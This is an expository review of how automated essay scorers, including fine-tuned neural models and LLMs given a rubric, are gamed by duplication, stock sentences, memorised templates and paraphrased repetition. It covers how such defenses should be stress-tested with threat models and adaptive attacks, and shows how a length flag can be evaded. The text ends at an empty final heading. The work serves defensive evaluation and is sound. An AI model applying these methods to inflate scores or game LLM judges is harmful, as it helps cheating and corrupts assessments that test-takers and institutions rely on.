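# Testing whether essay-scorer defenses hold against informed and LLM-assisted gaming

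## How essay scorers are gamed and defended

Automated essay scoring uses a computer program, called an essay scorer, to score essays. Developers train or instruct the scorer to agree with human raters, whose work is slow and expensive. The idea goes back to 1966, when Ellis Page scored 276 high-school essays with a program that measured 32 properties of each text. The program's scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the average human score. *Automated Evaluation of Writing* (Beigman Klebanov and Madnani, 2020) reports that by 2020 a program alone scored essays for the Pearson Test of English. Programs worked alongside human raters on the GRE, a graduate admissions test, and the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language.

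Page also saw the obvious objection that a shrewd student might work out what the program measures and supply it. This is gaming, which means writing or altering a response to get a higher score than its quality deserves. A defense is anything developers add to a scorer to stop gaming from working.

Essay scorers can be gamed because they compute scores from properties that accompany quality in ordinary essays. Page called these approximations "proxes" to distinguish them from the intrinsic qualities that human readers care about. Essay length is the clearest example. Someone with more to say about a topic usually writes more in the time allowed, so word count predicts the human score. *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Perelman's sustained case against automated scoring, estimates that length accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in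 scores when students have 25 minutes, about 20% when they have an hour, and 10% or less when they have three days. A writer who adds words without adding ideas breaks the link between length and quality, and the effect on the score depends on how the scorer works.

### Scorers built on hand-made features

The older scorers compute features that their developers chose. The best documented is e-rater, which the Educational Testing Service (ETS) has used since 1999. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a version with ten features. Four are rates of error in grammar, usage, mechanics and style. Two concern organization and development, two measure how rare and how long the words are, and two compare the essay's vocabulary with that of earlier essays at each score level. The program puts the features on a common scale, takes a weighted average and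 converts the result to a score from 1 to 6.

Organization and development generally carried the largest weights. The program measures organization by comparing the essay with a five-paragraph model (an introduction, three supported main points, and a conclusion). It measures development by the average length of those parts. The two features that depend on the topic carried only about 15% of the weight.

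Attali and Burstein designed the features to be fairly independent of length, for instance by dividing error counts by the number of words. Perelman replies that length still affects scores through organization and development, and cites a 2008 finding by two ETS researchers that both features track word count so closely that word count could replace them. ETS had already worried about this. Chodorow and Burstein (2004) found in *Beyond Essay Length* that an early e-rater explained little of the variation in human scores on TOEFL essays beyond what length explained, and that a later version did better. Either way, anyone who reads the published feature list can see that the scorer rewards five long paragraphs with rare words.

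### Neural scorers fine-tuned on human-scored essays

A neural scorer, which has no such list, turns the text into numbers. Its developers adjust its internal weights until its predictions come close to the human scores on a training set. This is called fine-tuning when the model has already learned general patterns of language. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, Ravindran and Choi (2025) fine-tuned the language model DeBERTa on about 15,500 student essays. On about 10,400 others, it reached a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.87. QWK is the usual measure of agreement with human raters, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Yet the model gave an essay a higher score when a second copy was pasted below the first.

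Neural scorers such as DeBERTa can pick up essay length without being designed to count words, and an experiment in *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring* (Jeon and Strube, 2021) suggests how. A common design produces a vector for each word of an essay and averages them, dividing the sum by the number of words, which removes most of the direct trace of length. Jeon and Strube instead divided by the average length of all essays on the same question, so that a longer essay kept a larger sum. On ASAP, a public set of American student essays in which length and human score correlate at about 0.70, this change raised a simple model's QWK from 0.736 to 0.766, level with the best neural scorers they compared it with. On TOEFL essays, where the correlation is 0.59, the change brought no gain.

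Jeon and Strube repeated the test with XLNet, a larger pretrained model, and the change made almost no difference even on ASAP (0.766 against 0.767). They take this as evidence that pretrained models learn real linguistic features. But the result would be the same if XLNet was already picking up essay length on its own. The DeBERTa result makes this second explanation hard to dismiss, though DeBERTa is a different model.

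### Large language models given a rubric

The newest scorers are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text and can write, revise and judge prose. The developer gives the LLM a rubric and an essay and asks for a score. The wording of the request is part of the scorer because it affects performance. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026), replacing a bare scale with the full rubric raised one model's QWK from 0.533 to 0.601.

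An LLM used this way has seen none of the test's human scores, so it has had less chance to learn that longer essays tend to score higher. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 18 open-weight LLMs (models that anyone can download) score 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0, a newer American collection. Human scores correlated with length at 0.73, and the typical model's scores at only 0.42. The typical model overrated the shortest fifth by about half a point and underrated the longest fifth by 0.78 points.

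Copying can even lower a score. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a scorer in which LLMs rate features of a response and a regression trained on human ratings combines them. The responses were short answers about handling difficult situations, scored from 1 to 5, and writing skill was not supposed to count. Duplicating each of 545 responses lowered the mean score from 3.11 to 2.82. Adding one stock sentence, a promise to approach the situation respectfully and without judgment, raised it to 3.28. The sentence fits almost any question, and its small gain came through a proxy for quality other than length.

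A scorer can also become vulnerable to padding again if its developer adds word count to improve accuracy. None of the 18 models reached a QWK of 0.70, the usual requirement for operational scoring; the highest was 0.604. (The best proprietary model reached 0.748, but on only 50 essays.) When Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-scored essays to convert word count into scores, word count alone reached 0.688, higher than every open-weight LLM. Combining it with the three best LLMs gave 0.758, about the same as the agreement between two human raters. In the one fit they print, the combined score is 0.57 times the mean LLM score plus 1.39 times the natural logarithm of the word count, minus a constant. Doubling the word count therefore adds 0.96, and the bands for scores 2 to 5 are between 0.65 and 0.95 wide. Pasting the essay in twice would add about a point unless the mean LLM score fell by about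 1.7 points.

It is less clear what an LLM does respond to. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, examined the internal activations of 25 small LLMs. They used another model to spoil good essays on one criterion at a time, then found the direction in the activations that separated the good version from the spoiled one. If the criteria worked separately, pushing the activations along the "grammar" direction should help an essay with spoiled grammar the most. Pushing along the "vocabulary" direction helped almost as much; the matching direction was better by about 2%. These were base models with no training to follow instructions, so the result may not carry over to the larger models in use. Still, it is a reason to doubt that an LLM checks each line of the rubric just because its scores agree with human ones.

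### What agreement on honest essays leaves out

Developers judge all three kinds of scorer mainly by agreement, and QWK is the index that *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a synthesis of 65 studies, found most often. It compares the squared gaps between human and machine scores with those that chance would produce:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

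The numerator is the average squared gap over all the essays. The denominator is the average squared gap expected if the machine's scores were shuffled randomly among the essays. Because the gaps are squared, a three-point miss counts nine times as much as a one-point miss.

A scorer can agree closely with human scores and still be easy to game. Suppose a test set has 1,000 honest essays, 250 at each of the human scores 2, 3, 4 and 5. The scorer uses each score equally often, matches the human on 600 essays and misses by one point on 400. Its average squared miss is 0.4, the average expected by chance is 2.5, and QWK is 1 − 0.4/2.5 = 0.84. If ten gamed essays that deserve a 2 are added and get a 5, each gains three points, but QWK over all 1,010 essays drops by only 0.03, to 0.81, still well above 0.70. A scorer that gave all ten the 2 they deserve would stay at 0.84. When the test set contains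 no gamed essays, as is normal for collections of ordinary student writing, the two scorers get the same QWK.

This happens with real scorers. *Neural Automated Essay Scoring and Coherence Modeling for Adversarially Crafted Input* (Farag, Yannakoudakis and Briscoe, 2018) compared several neural scorers on ASAP. The scorer with the highest agreement on the original essays ranked an intact essay above one with its sentences shuffled less often than chance would. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited writing specialists, linguists, testing experts and programmers to write essays that e-rater would misjudge. According to a summary by NCTE, the American association of English teachers, human readers came within a point of each other 92% of the time, while e-rater came within a point of the readers 65% of the time and more often scored too high than too low.

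Attali and Burstein conceded in 2006 that essay scores based on length alone agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with each other, and wrote that "clearly, such a system is not valid."

### Ways of gaming, and three defenses

The main ways of gaming are these:

- Repetition: the writer copies sentences or whole paragraphs to make the essay longer, which earned some of the essays in the e-rater study the top score of 6.
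- Inserted vocabulary: the writer adds rare words, such as the surplus synonyms and needless technical terms that, according to *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), can mislead a measure of vocabulary.
- Memorised templates: the writer learns a frame of stock phrases for introducing claims and arguments, and fits it around any topic.
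- Nonsense generators: a program such as BABEL turns a few keywords into a grammatical essay that means nothing.
- LLM-written text: the writer has an LLM produce or polish prose that is fluent, on topic and new each time, whether or not it has much to say.

Against these, developers have built three main defenses, and each rests on an assumption about the gamer.

A coherence model scores how well the sentences of a text connect. Farag and colleagues' model scores three sentences at a time and averages the results. If an essay's predicted score exceeds its coherence score by more than a set margin, the system flags the essay and gives it zero. This assumes that gamers submit sentences that are well formed individually but do not follow from each other. The assumption fits shuffled text, but it fits memorised templates less well and probably does not fit LLM prose at all.

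Augmentation means adding simulated gaming responses, with suitable labels, to the scorer's training data. Farag and colleagues also did this by shuffling the sentences of high-scoring essays, giving the results a coherence label of zero, and training on them together with the real essays. The developer assumes that real gaming will resemble the simulated responses.

An anomaly filter flags unusual responses for rejection or human review. This relies on gamed responses looking different from honest ones. Attali and Burstein mention that e-rater flags "anomalous and bad-faith essays" and declines to score them, but they do not describe how it detects them. Withholding that detail may itself help protect against gaming.

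Repeated paragraphs fooled e-rater in the 2001 study, and Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014), in a later chapter also called *Stumping e-rater*, report that subsequent versions gained flags as a result. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) write that developers "almost certainly will not think of everything" and depend partly on the writing community to find weak points. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani call this cycle of gaming and patching a cat-and-mouse game, and give it as one reason why many standardized tests keep a human rater. A developer who has just added a flag for repeated paragraphs can show that it catches them. But writers who learn about the flag can paraphrase the paragraph instead, and an LLM can now do that for them in seconds. Testing a defense only against the gaming that prompted it therefore doesn't show whether it still works once writers know about it.

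## Stating what the attacker knows, can do and wants

Whether a defense holds depends on who attacks it. A test therefore starts with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and can do, and what would count as success.

A threat model, a term from computer security, states what an attacker knows, can do and wants. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) count it as part of the defense in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, their guidelines for testing defenses of machine-learning systems. They argue that without a threat model, a claim that a defense works is often either impossible or trivial to refute. If a developer says only that a filter "detects gaming", a critic can always find some text that gets through, and the developer can always answer that no real student would write it.

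### Knowledge, access and means

The least informed attacker knows nothing about the defense. Fixed perturbation sets test scorers against this kind of attacker. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020), for example, treats every scorer as a black box and alters ASAP essays in the same ways for each one. Carlini and colleagues regard resistance to an unaware attacker as a bare minimum that gives no reason to expect resistance to other attackers.

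An attacker may instead have a public description of the scorer, such as the list of e-rater's features that Attali and Burstein published, or the model itself, with its weights and thresholds. Having the model is realistic when the developer releases them, as the makers of the toolkit did, or when the scorer is an open-weight LLM with a published rubric, since anyone can then run much the same scorer themselves.

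Security researchers usually assume that the attacker will learn how a defense works, even though many developers would prefer to keep it secret, and they design systems that stay safe anyway. This rule is known as Kerckhoffs' principle. Carlini and colleagues allow small secrets if the defender can easily replace them after a leak and nobody can extract them by querying the system. An encryption key meets both conditions, but a filter's rule for flagging essays probably meets neither. A leak would force the developer to design and validate a new filter, and anyone who can submit essays and see which ones the filter flags can gradually work out the rule. A random draw of essays for human review would be a better secret, since the developer makes a fresh draw each time.

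An attacker's access is separate from their knowledge. A candidate in an exam hall gets one attempt and cannot revise in response to the score. A practice service that returns scores lets a writer revise and resubmit. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) studied this situation with image classifiers in *The Adaptive Arms Race*. Their attacker saw only the classifier's final decision on each picture, and used reinforcement learning to adjust both the pictures and the way it disguised its queries. It got past Blacklight, a defense that looks for suspiciously similar queries. A writer using an essay practice service could find a way around a defense in the same manner, even if the service's owner publishes nothing. Experiments are needed to measure how well repeated revision works against an essay scorer.

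The attacker can also build a copy of the scorer. Carlini and colleagues recommend that testers train a substitute as similar as possible to the defended model and try attacks that fool the substitute on the real one, because attacks on one image classifier often work on another. An attacker could build a substitute essay scorer from public materials, using human-scored essays from ASAP and code and trained weights from the toolkit. But gaming may transfer less reliably between essay scorers. Pasting in a second copy of the text raised scores from the fine-tuned DeBERTa model and lowered them from the LLM-based scorer that Walsh and Ivan tested, although the two scored different kinds of response.

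Finally, the attacker may have to rely on memory or may have an LLM. Supervision does not remove the LLM completely, because a candidate can use one at home to prepare phrases and examples to memorise. Some combinations are more plausible than others:

| Attacker | Knowledge | Access | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncoached exam candidate | None | One sitting | Memory |
| Coached exam candidate | Public description | One sitting, after practice with scores | Memory, with material prepared by an LLM |
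| Student doing scored coursework | Public description | Repeated scores | LLM |
| Researcher or maker of a gaming tool | The model itself | Unlimited use of a copy | LLM and custom software |

A tester can choose any row, as long as the attacker would really face its limits. A cap on practice submissions is fair if the service enforces it, but a cap on how many drafts a student's own LLM may write is not. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) makes the same point about computing time. If an attack on one defense takes one second and an equally successful attack on another takes ten, the second defense is no more robust.

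### Measuring success against human raters

The attacker wants a higher score than the text deserves, so a tester needs a way to establish the deserved score, usually by having trained people rate the text. According to ETS's *R&D Connections* series, these raters can judge relevance to the question, the quality of the argument and whether the claims are true, and they need training, certification and continued monitoring. They should also rate blind, without knowing which texts are attempts at gaming or what score the program gave. Score inflation is the program's score minus the raters' score.

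Many published tests instead report score change, the altered essay's score minus the original's, which needs no new human ratings. Three made-up cases show how this can mislead.

| Alteration | Scorer, before and after | Human raters, before and after | Score change | Score inflation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An LLM adds a relevant example | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | +1 | 0 |
| The writer swaps in rare words | 3, 4 | 3, 3 | +1 | 1 |
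| An LLM replaces the reasons with filler of equal length | 4, 4 | 4, 2 | 0 | 2 |

Score change does not distinguish the first two cases, though in the first the essay improved and the scorer was right to reward it. It also fails to detect the third case, which is the worst. LLMs make the first case common, because a request to "improve" an essay can produce real improvement along with padding. When an LLM writes the whole text, there is no original from which to compute a change.

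Score inflation needs a baseline too, because scorers miss by a point on many honest essays and some overscore whole groups of writers. The tester should have the same raters score honest essays on the same questions, then measure how much more the gamed essays are inflated.

How much a writer gains from an inflated machine score also depends on how the testing program uses that score. *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) describes the "check score model" used for GRE essays. One human rates the essay, and e-rater's score serves as a check on that rating. If the two roughly agree, the human score stands. If they don't, a second human reads the essay, and the final score comes from the humans alone. Suppose a gamed essay gets a 6 from e-rater and the 2 it deserves from a human. A program that relied on e-rater alone would report 6, and one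 that averaged the two scores would report 4. Under the check score model, the essay would go to a second human, and e-rater's 6 would not count toward the final score.

### Attacks designed for the defense

Under the standard definition, from Athalye and colleagues, an adaptive attack is one "constructed after a defense has been completely specified". The attacker uses knowledge of the defense and is restricted only by the threat model. If the developer then changes the defense, the tester has to attack the new version.

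Their own experiments show why the order matters. They studied image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by changing the pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference. Attackers usually find such a change by following the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the pixels most increase the classifier's error. Of nine recent defenses, seven made the gradient useless, which weakened the usual attacks. Athalye and colleagues built attacks that worked around the missing gradient, and broke six of these defenses completely and the seventh partly. One defense changed how the classifier encodes each pixel and added training on attacked images. Its accuracy was 80% against an attack that its designers built for it, but 30% against the new attack. That was lower than the roughly 50% achieved by training on attacked images without the encoding.

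They also recommend running many attacks and counting the best one for each item, and not just reporting whichever attack does best on average. Suppose a tester tries three attacks on four essays and records the points of score inflation that each gains:

| | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Best for this essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Essay 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Essay 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
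| Essay 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

The best single attack gains 0.5 points on average. A writer who picks the right attack each time gains 1.25. If $g(a,x)$ is the gain from attack $a$ on essay $x$, then in general

$$\max_{a}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\ g(a,x)\ \le\ \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\ \max_{a}\ g(a,x)$$

Which side applies depends on access. A candidate who has memorised one method gets at most the 0.5. A student with a practice service can try all three versions and submit the one that scores highest. If the three deserve about the same score, that version will also be the most inflated.

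The larger figure is easy to exaggerate, though, because human ratings are noisy. A tester who picks the version with the largest measured gap will tend to pick versions that the raters happened to mark harshly. A safer method is to pick the version with the highest automated score, as the student would, and send only that one to the raters. This also cuts the cost from three ratings per essay to one.

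### What carries over from images

Adaptive tests soon became normal in research on images, but many were still too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defenses tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They circumvented thirteen defenses from leading conferences without needing new techniques, even though the designers of almost all of them had run an adaptive test. The designers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense, without working out how to adapt it to the new one.

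Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate how often defenses fail. But it does mean that when a designer reports that an adaptive attack failed, the report is weak evidence unless the designer explains how the attack was fitted to the defense. There is little reason to expect better of essay scorers, where designers usually test their own defenses.

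Several of Tramèr and colleagues' lessons apply directly to essays. Their attacks were simpler than those the defenses' designers had tried, and targeted the one or two components that mattered. For instance, a writer who keeps the coherence score high avoids Farag and colleagues' flag. Tramèr and colleagues also found attacks that maximised a quantity unrelated to real success, so that even a perfect search would have failed. A tester who tells an LLM only to raise the score risks the same mistake, since the LLM can comply by writing a better essay. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defense needs its own analysis. An LLM agent that can read a defense's code may now be able to do part of that work.

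Other parts of the method do not apply to essays, because essays have no equivalent of the invisible change. A picture of a cat with imperceptibly altered pixels is still a picture of a cat, so a tester can check thousands of attacks without asking a person. Any change to an essay is visible and may make it better or worse. Limiting the number of changed words would not help, because one added "not" can ruin an argument, while a complete rewrite can leave the quality unchanged. Carlini and colleagues mention malware as another field where changes need not be small, as long as the altered program still does harm. An attack on an essay scorer must produce a text that does not deserve its score, and the tester needs human raters to establish that. An attacker can query a scorer thousands of times, but few testers can pay for thousands of human ratings.

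### An early informed test of e-rater

Long before this work on images, Powers and colleagues asked 27 writers, including undergraduates, linguistics professors and ETS's own assessment specialists, to trick e-rater. Wendler and Bridgeman's volume includes the researchers' own summary of the study. The writers received a description of e-rater's general approach, its specific techniques and the cue words it looked for. The researchers gave each writer two GRE questions from a set of four and asked for two essays on each, one that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low. Two trained readers then scored the essays, knowing the general aim of the study but not what each writer had intended.

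The writers submitted 63 essays. Of the 30 that they expected to score too high, 26 (87%) did. In these 26, e-rater's score exceeded the readers' average by half a point in six cases, 1 to 1.5 points in twelve, two to three points in five, and three or more in three. Two-thirds of the 30 attempts gained at least a point on a six-point scale, and the successful ones gained at least 1.3 points on average. Attempts to get too low a score succeeded less often, in 10 of 24 cases (42%). Across all the essays, the two readers' scores correlated at 0.82 with each other, while e-rater's correlated at only 0.42 and 0.37 with theirs.

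Repetition, exact or reworded, worked best. Some writers repeated a paragraph but reworded its first sentence, replaced a few key words and reordered the rest, which a check for identical paragraphs would miss. Others rambled or argued badly while using relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. NCTE's *Machine Scoring Fails the Test* reports that some writers got a 6 by borrowing key phrases from the question and agreeing with it, when the task was to analyse it.

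The 87% probably overstates the writers' skill. If e-rater tended to overrate unusual essays, many of these would have scored too high whatever the writer intended, and the design did not include honest essays by the same people for comparison. The readers may also have marked more strictly because they knew what the study was about. Still, gaps of two points or more in eight of 30 attempts are hard to explain by strict marking alone.

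These writers had a detailed description of the scorer, their own skill and no LLM. The summary mentions no chance to see a score and revise. They attacked the scorer before ETS added filters for repeated words and for essays that share little vocabulary with the question. An adaptive test of those filters would have meant describing the filters to the same writers and asking them to try again.

### Candidates, coaches and tools

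A developer can object that exam candidates are much weaker attackers than security researchers. Candidates have limited time, cannot inspect the model and, in a supervised exam, have no LLM. A defense that fails against a specialist may be good enough against them.

*Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) tested LLM examinees, using other LLMs to judge whether their answers matched a reference answer. The researchers told the examinees to game the judge, for instance by including several answers when unsure. In every experiment but one, which used a small judge, these instructions produced lower scores than ordinary ones, so having an LLM and wanting to cheat was not enough to raise scores. But the instructions were fixed in advance, so the result may not hold for an attacker who learns from each failure.

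Weak attackers have succeeded against other systems. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) simulated medical students who were unsure of an answer. The grader compared each response with earlier ones that humans had marked. Before any defense was added, it accepted 6.1% of responses made of words copied from the question, 18.9% of ChatGPT summaries of the question, and 43.5% of responses that mixed a correct answer with plausible wrong ones. These attacks required no knowledge of the grader's internals. However, the responses were short answers, and an essay leaves less room for listing possibilities.

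The main reply to the objection is that candidates don't have to discover methods themselves. Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack is enough to show that a defense can fail. A coach also needs only one to teach. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman concedes that no student could run that nonsense generator in an exam, but argues that test-preparation companies know e-rater's flaws and teach students to exploit them. Research does reach candidates and their teachers. PowerScore, a test-preparation company, tells GRE candidates on its blog that e-rater cannot understand a text's meaning. TOEFL Resources' *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*, a post for teachers, passes on a finding that human raters treat memorised template text in GRE essays neutrally, while e-rater may overrate it.

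It is less certain whether coaching has raised machine scores on a large scale. Wendler and Bridgeman report that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a standard deviation above human raters, with no such gap for Taiwan, where candidates share the language. Memorised templates could explain the difference. But Wendler and Bridgeman also report that e-rater was too lenient on grammar and overvalued long essays, which could produce a gap even if no one was trying to game the scorer.

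A tester can meet the objection by splitting the attack into two stages. Specialists with full knowledge of the defense look for methods that work and write each one up as a page of advice or a prompt for an LLM. Ordinary candidates then follow the advice under real exam conditions, and blind raters score what they write. A method that works only for the specialists is a smaller threat to a supervised exam, but it still threatens coursework if someone can turn it into software.

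## What fixed sets of altered essays can show

Most published tests of essay scorers are much simpler than a staged attack by specialists and candidates. The tester applies one rule to alter a set of real essays, runs the original and altered versions through the scorer, and reports the mean score change. A fixed perturbation set is a group of such rules chosen in advance, without regard to the defense being tested.

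### From score lift to a public toolkit

In *Managing What We Can Measure*, Higgins and Heilman (2014) proposed a framework for developers to assess the risk of gaming before putting a scorer into use, a step they found missing from earlier research. They demonstrated the framework on open-source programs that score short answers. Repeating the answer, or adding words from the question or academic vocabulary, could fool these programs.

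Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019), in *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines*, an ETS patent, describe the procedure in more detail. They measure each alteration by its "score lift":

$$\text{score lift}(m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{Score}\big(s_m(R_i)\big) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{Score}(R_i)$$

Here $R_i$ is one of $N$ responses, and $s_m(R_i)$ is the same response after alteration $m$. Score lift is therefore the mean score change.

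The patent also covers combinations. In its example, the inventors tested three scoring engines on ten questions, using 54 combinations of up to two extra copies of the response, up to 30 words from the question, and up to 30 academic words. On four of the ten questions, the best combination raised the weakest engine's scores by more than a point, while two extra copies alone raised them by only 0.18 points on average across the questions. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the larger one comes from the engine's worst questions, but a tester who had tried only repetition would have thought this engine fairly safe.

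When there are too many combinations to try, Higgins and colleagues suggest search methods that skip the unpromising ones. For instance, if four copies of a response score lower than three, the program doesn't try five. This resembles an adaptive attack, but the search covers only the patent's "predetermined transformations", so it can find the best combination of those but no transformation that the designers left out.

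The procedure also stops too early, because nobody attacks the engine again after the tester finds a weakness and the developer adjusts for it. One adjustment in the patent is to flag responses that are more than four standard deviations longer than average. Suppose that essays on some question average 400 words, with a standard deviation of 150. Only essays longer than 1,000 words would be flagged, so a writer could paste in a second copy of a 400-word essay and submit the resulting 800 words without triggering the flag.

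*Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, by Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues, lists 15 alterations. Eight add text, such as song lyrics, repeated sentences, or true or false statements. Three delete sentences. Another three introduce bad grammar, swap in ill-fitting synonyms, or shuffle the sentences, and the last replaces the whole essay with nonsense generated by BABEL. The researchers altered 2,600 responses and ran them through five scorers.

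They reported how many responses gained points, how many lost points, and by how much. This is more informative than a mean, because gains and losses can cancel out. When they deleted sentences, one neural scorer raised the scores of 54% of the responses by an average of 30% of the scale and lowered the others by an average of 22%. The mean change would be only about 6%, which would hide how erratic the scorer was.

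The best-performing scorer gave lower scores to about 90% of responses after they were altered, whether by additions, deletions or modifications. Yet it gave nonsense essays generated by BABEL an average of 33.9 out of 60 on one question.

Kabra and colleagues also surveyed 200 people about the altered responses. Some saw the original and its score before they scored the altered version, and others scored both. Their answers help to interpret a scorer that doesn't react, because an unchanged score is wrong if the essay got worse:

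| Alteration | Raters who marked it lower | Raters who marked it higher | Average drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentences | 71.6% | 13.6% | 15.6% |
| Shuffled sentences | 68.6% | 14.5% | 24.2% |
| Added false statements | 79.9% | 10.6% | 23.9% |
| Added song lyrics | 91.8% | 3.2% | 32.8% |

These numbers are rough. The raters were survey participants, not trained essay raters, and some of them knew which version was the original. The paper's text says all of them marked the altered versions lower, but its table contradicts this. Two other rows of that table, for deleted sentences and added Wikipedia text, contain identical figures, so one is probably a copying error.

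### Two studies of duplication

Ravindran and Choi found that adding a second copy of the text raised scores from their DeBERTa model, while Walsh and Ivan found that it lowered scores from their GPT-5-based scorer of short answers about difficult situations. Both pairs also tried other alterations. Because one scale runs from 1 to 6 and the other from 1 to 5, the table also gives each mean change as a share of the scale.

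| Alteration | Ravindran and Choi | Walsh and Ivan |
|---|---|---|
| One extra copy of the text | +0.93 (+19%) | −0.29 (−7%) |
| Two extra copies | +1.28 (+26%) | not tried |
| Shuffled blocks of text | −0.06 (−1%) | not tried |
| A paragraph of empty, fancy prose | −0.05 (−1%) | not tried |
| Ten words typical of high-scoring essays | −0.09 (−2%) | not tried |
| A sentence restating the scenario | not tried | +0.01 (0%) |
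| A stock sentence | not tried | +0.17 (+4%) |
| Answer moved to a question on another skill | not tried | −1.42 (−36%) |

Duplication raised DeBERTa's score for almost every essay. After rounding, nearly 80% of essays gained at least a point from one extra copy. With two extra copies, about half gained one point and another 40% gained two. Essays that deserved a 3 gained the most from two extra copies, 1.49 points on average, while those that deserved a 6 had no room to rise.

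The inflation was probably larger than these changes. If human raters lowered a duplicated essay's score by 15.6%, as the toolkit's raters did for repeated sentences, an essay worth 3 would fall to about 2.5. DeBERTa would give the same duplicated essay about 4, nearly 1.5 points more than the raters.

The shuffling result is harder to interpret because Ravindran and Choi shuffled the blocks of text between line breaks, which are often whole paragraphs. Sentences within a block stayed in order, and an essay typed as a single block didn't change at all. But shuffling individual sentences has also had little effect on other neural scorers. In *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021), it changed the scores from three neural models by 10%, 2% and 3%. Such small changes are a failure, since most of the toolkit's raters marked shuffled essays down.

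Walsh and Ivan's results look much better. They report effects as Cohen's d, which divides the mean change by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Duplication had a d of −0.24 and the stock sentence had a d of 0.16. Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer but had practically no effect on scores, so this scorer was not simply rewarding length.

Some of these effects may be noise. The baseline comes from a single scoring of the unaltered answers, so it doesn't show how much scores vary between runs. When Walsh and Ivan randomly corrupted 10% of the characters, the mean score rose by 0.10, though the corruption is unlikely to have improved the answers. The 0.17 gain from the stock sentence is not much larger.

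The spread of the scores, however, suggests that the stock sentence had a real effect. It reduced the standard deviation from 1.17 to 1.02, while restating the scenario reduced it only to 1.14. An equal gain for every answer would have left the spread unchanged, so weak answers probably gained more than 0.17 and strong ones less.

Walsh and Ivan's off-topic test, which moved each answer to a different question, also found a weakness that its headline figure doesn't show. The mean score fell from 3.11 to 1.69 when the new question assessed a different skill, but only to 2.38 when it assessed the same one. A coached candidate would more likely stay within the same skill, memorising one good answer about collaboration and using it for every collaboration question. If an answer to the wrong question deserves a 1, the mean of 2.38 is 1.38 points too high. Only 13% of these answers got the minimum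 score. The experiment also moved answers of every quality, so a strong memorised answer might score above the average.

Both researchers work for Acuity Insights, the company that administers the test. They reported the stock sentence's effect and caution that they tried only one such phrase on one scorer. But their employer benefits if the scorer looks robust, and they chose which alterations to try. Ravindran and Choi also work for a test provider, ETS, but they reported a serious weakness. A conflict of interest matters more when a scorer passes than when it fails, because a pass depends on how hard the testers looked for weaknesses.

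### Why duplication helped in one study and hurt in the other

The most likely explanation is the data each scorer was trained on. Ravindran and Choi trained DeBERTa to predict human scores directly from student essays in the PERSUADE collection. ASAP 2.0 extends that collection, and Rangel and Davalos found that its human scores closely follow essay length. Students rarely submit an essay with its full text repeated, so ordinary training essays do little to teach a model that a second copy adds nothing.

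In Walsh and Ivan's system, the regression uses only the features that the LLMs extract, such as signs of collaboration, so a second copy of an answer adds no new signs. When LLMs score essays directly, their scores also correlate less with length than human scores do, and Kucia and colleagues found the same pattern. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, LLM judges gave verbose answers lower marks.

This explains why duplication failed to help, but not why it hurt. Walsh and Ivan suggest that the second copy made the answers less clear. That is plausible, since an LLM can detect repetition and penalise it, but they did not test this explanation.

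Walsh and Ivan's answers were also shorter, averaging 54 words, or 107 after duplication, while the median essay in ASAP 2.0 has 345. Length is a better indicator of quality in essays because an essay needs room to develop an argument, whereas a short answer can show the behaviour that raters want in a single sentence.

The two tests also measure different things. Acuity's test isn't meant to measure writing skill, and writing style has little effect on its scores. When Walsh and Ivan had an LLM reword the answers, the mean score was 2.89 at about a third-grade reading level and 3.22 at a level above the end of high school. An essay scorer should reward good writing, so it can't ignore style to the same extent, which gives writers more to exploit.

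These differences all occur together, so the two studies can't show which difference matters most. A tester could separate them by giving duplicated PERSUADE essays to an LLM with a rubric and to a system that extracts features first. Until someone runs that test, the results don't justify a general claim that LLM-based scorers resist duplication.

### What a pass covers

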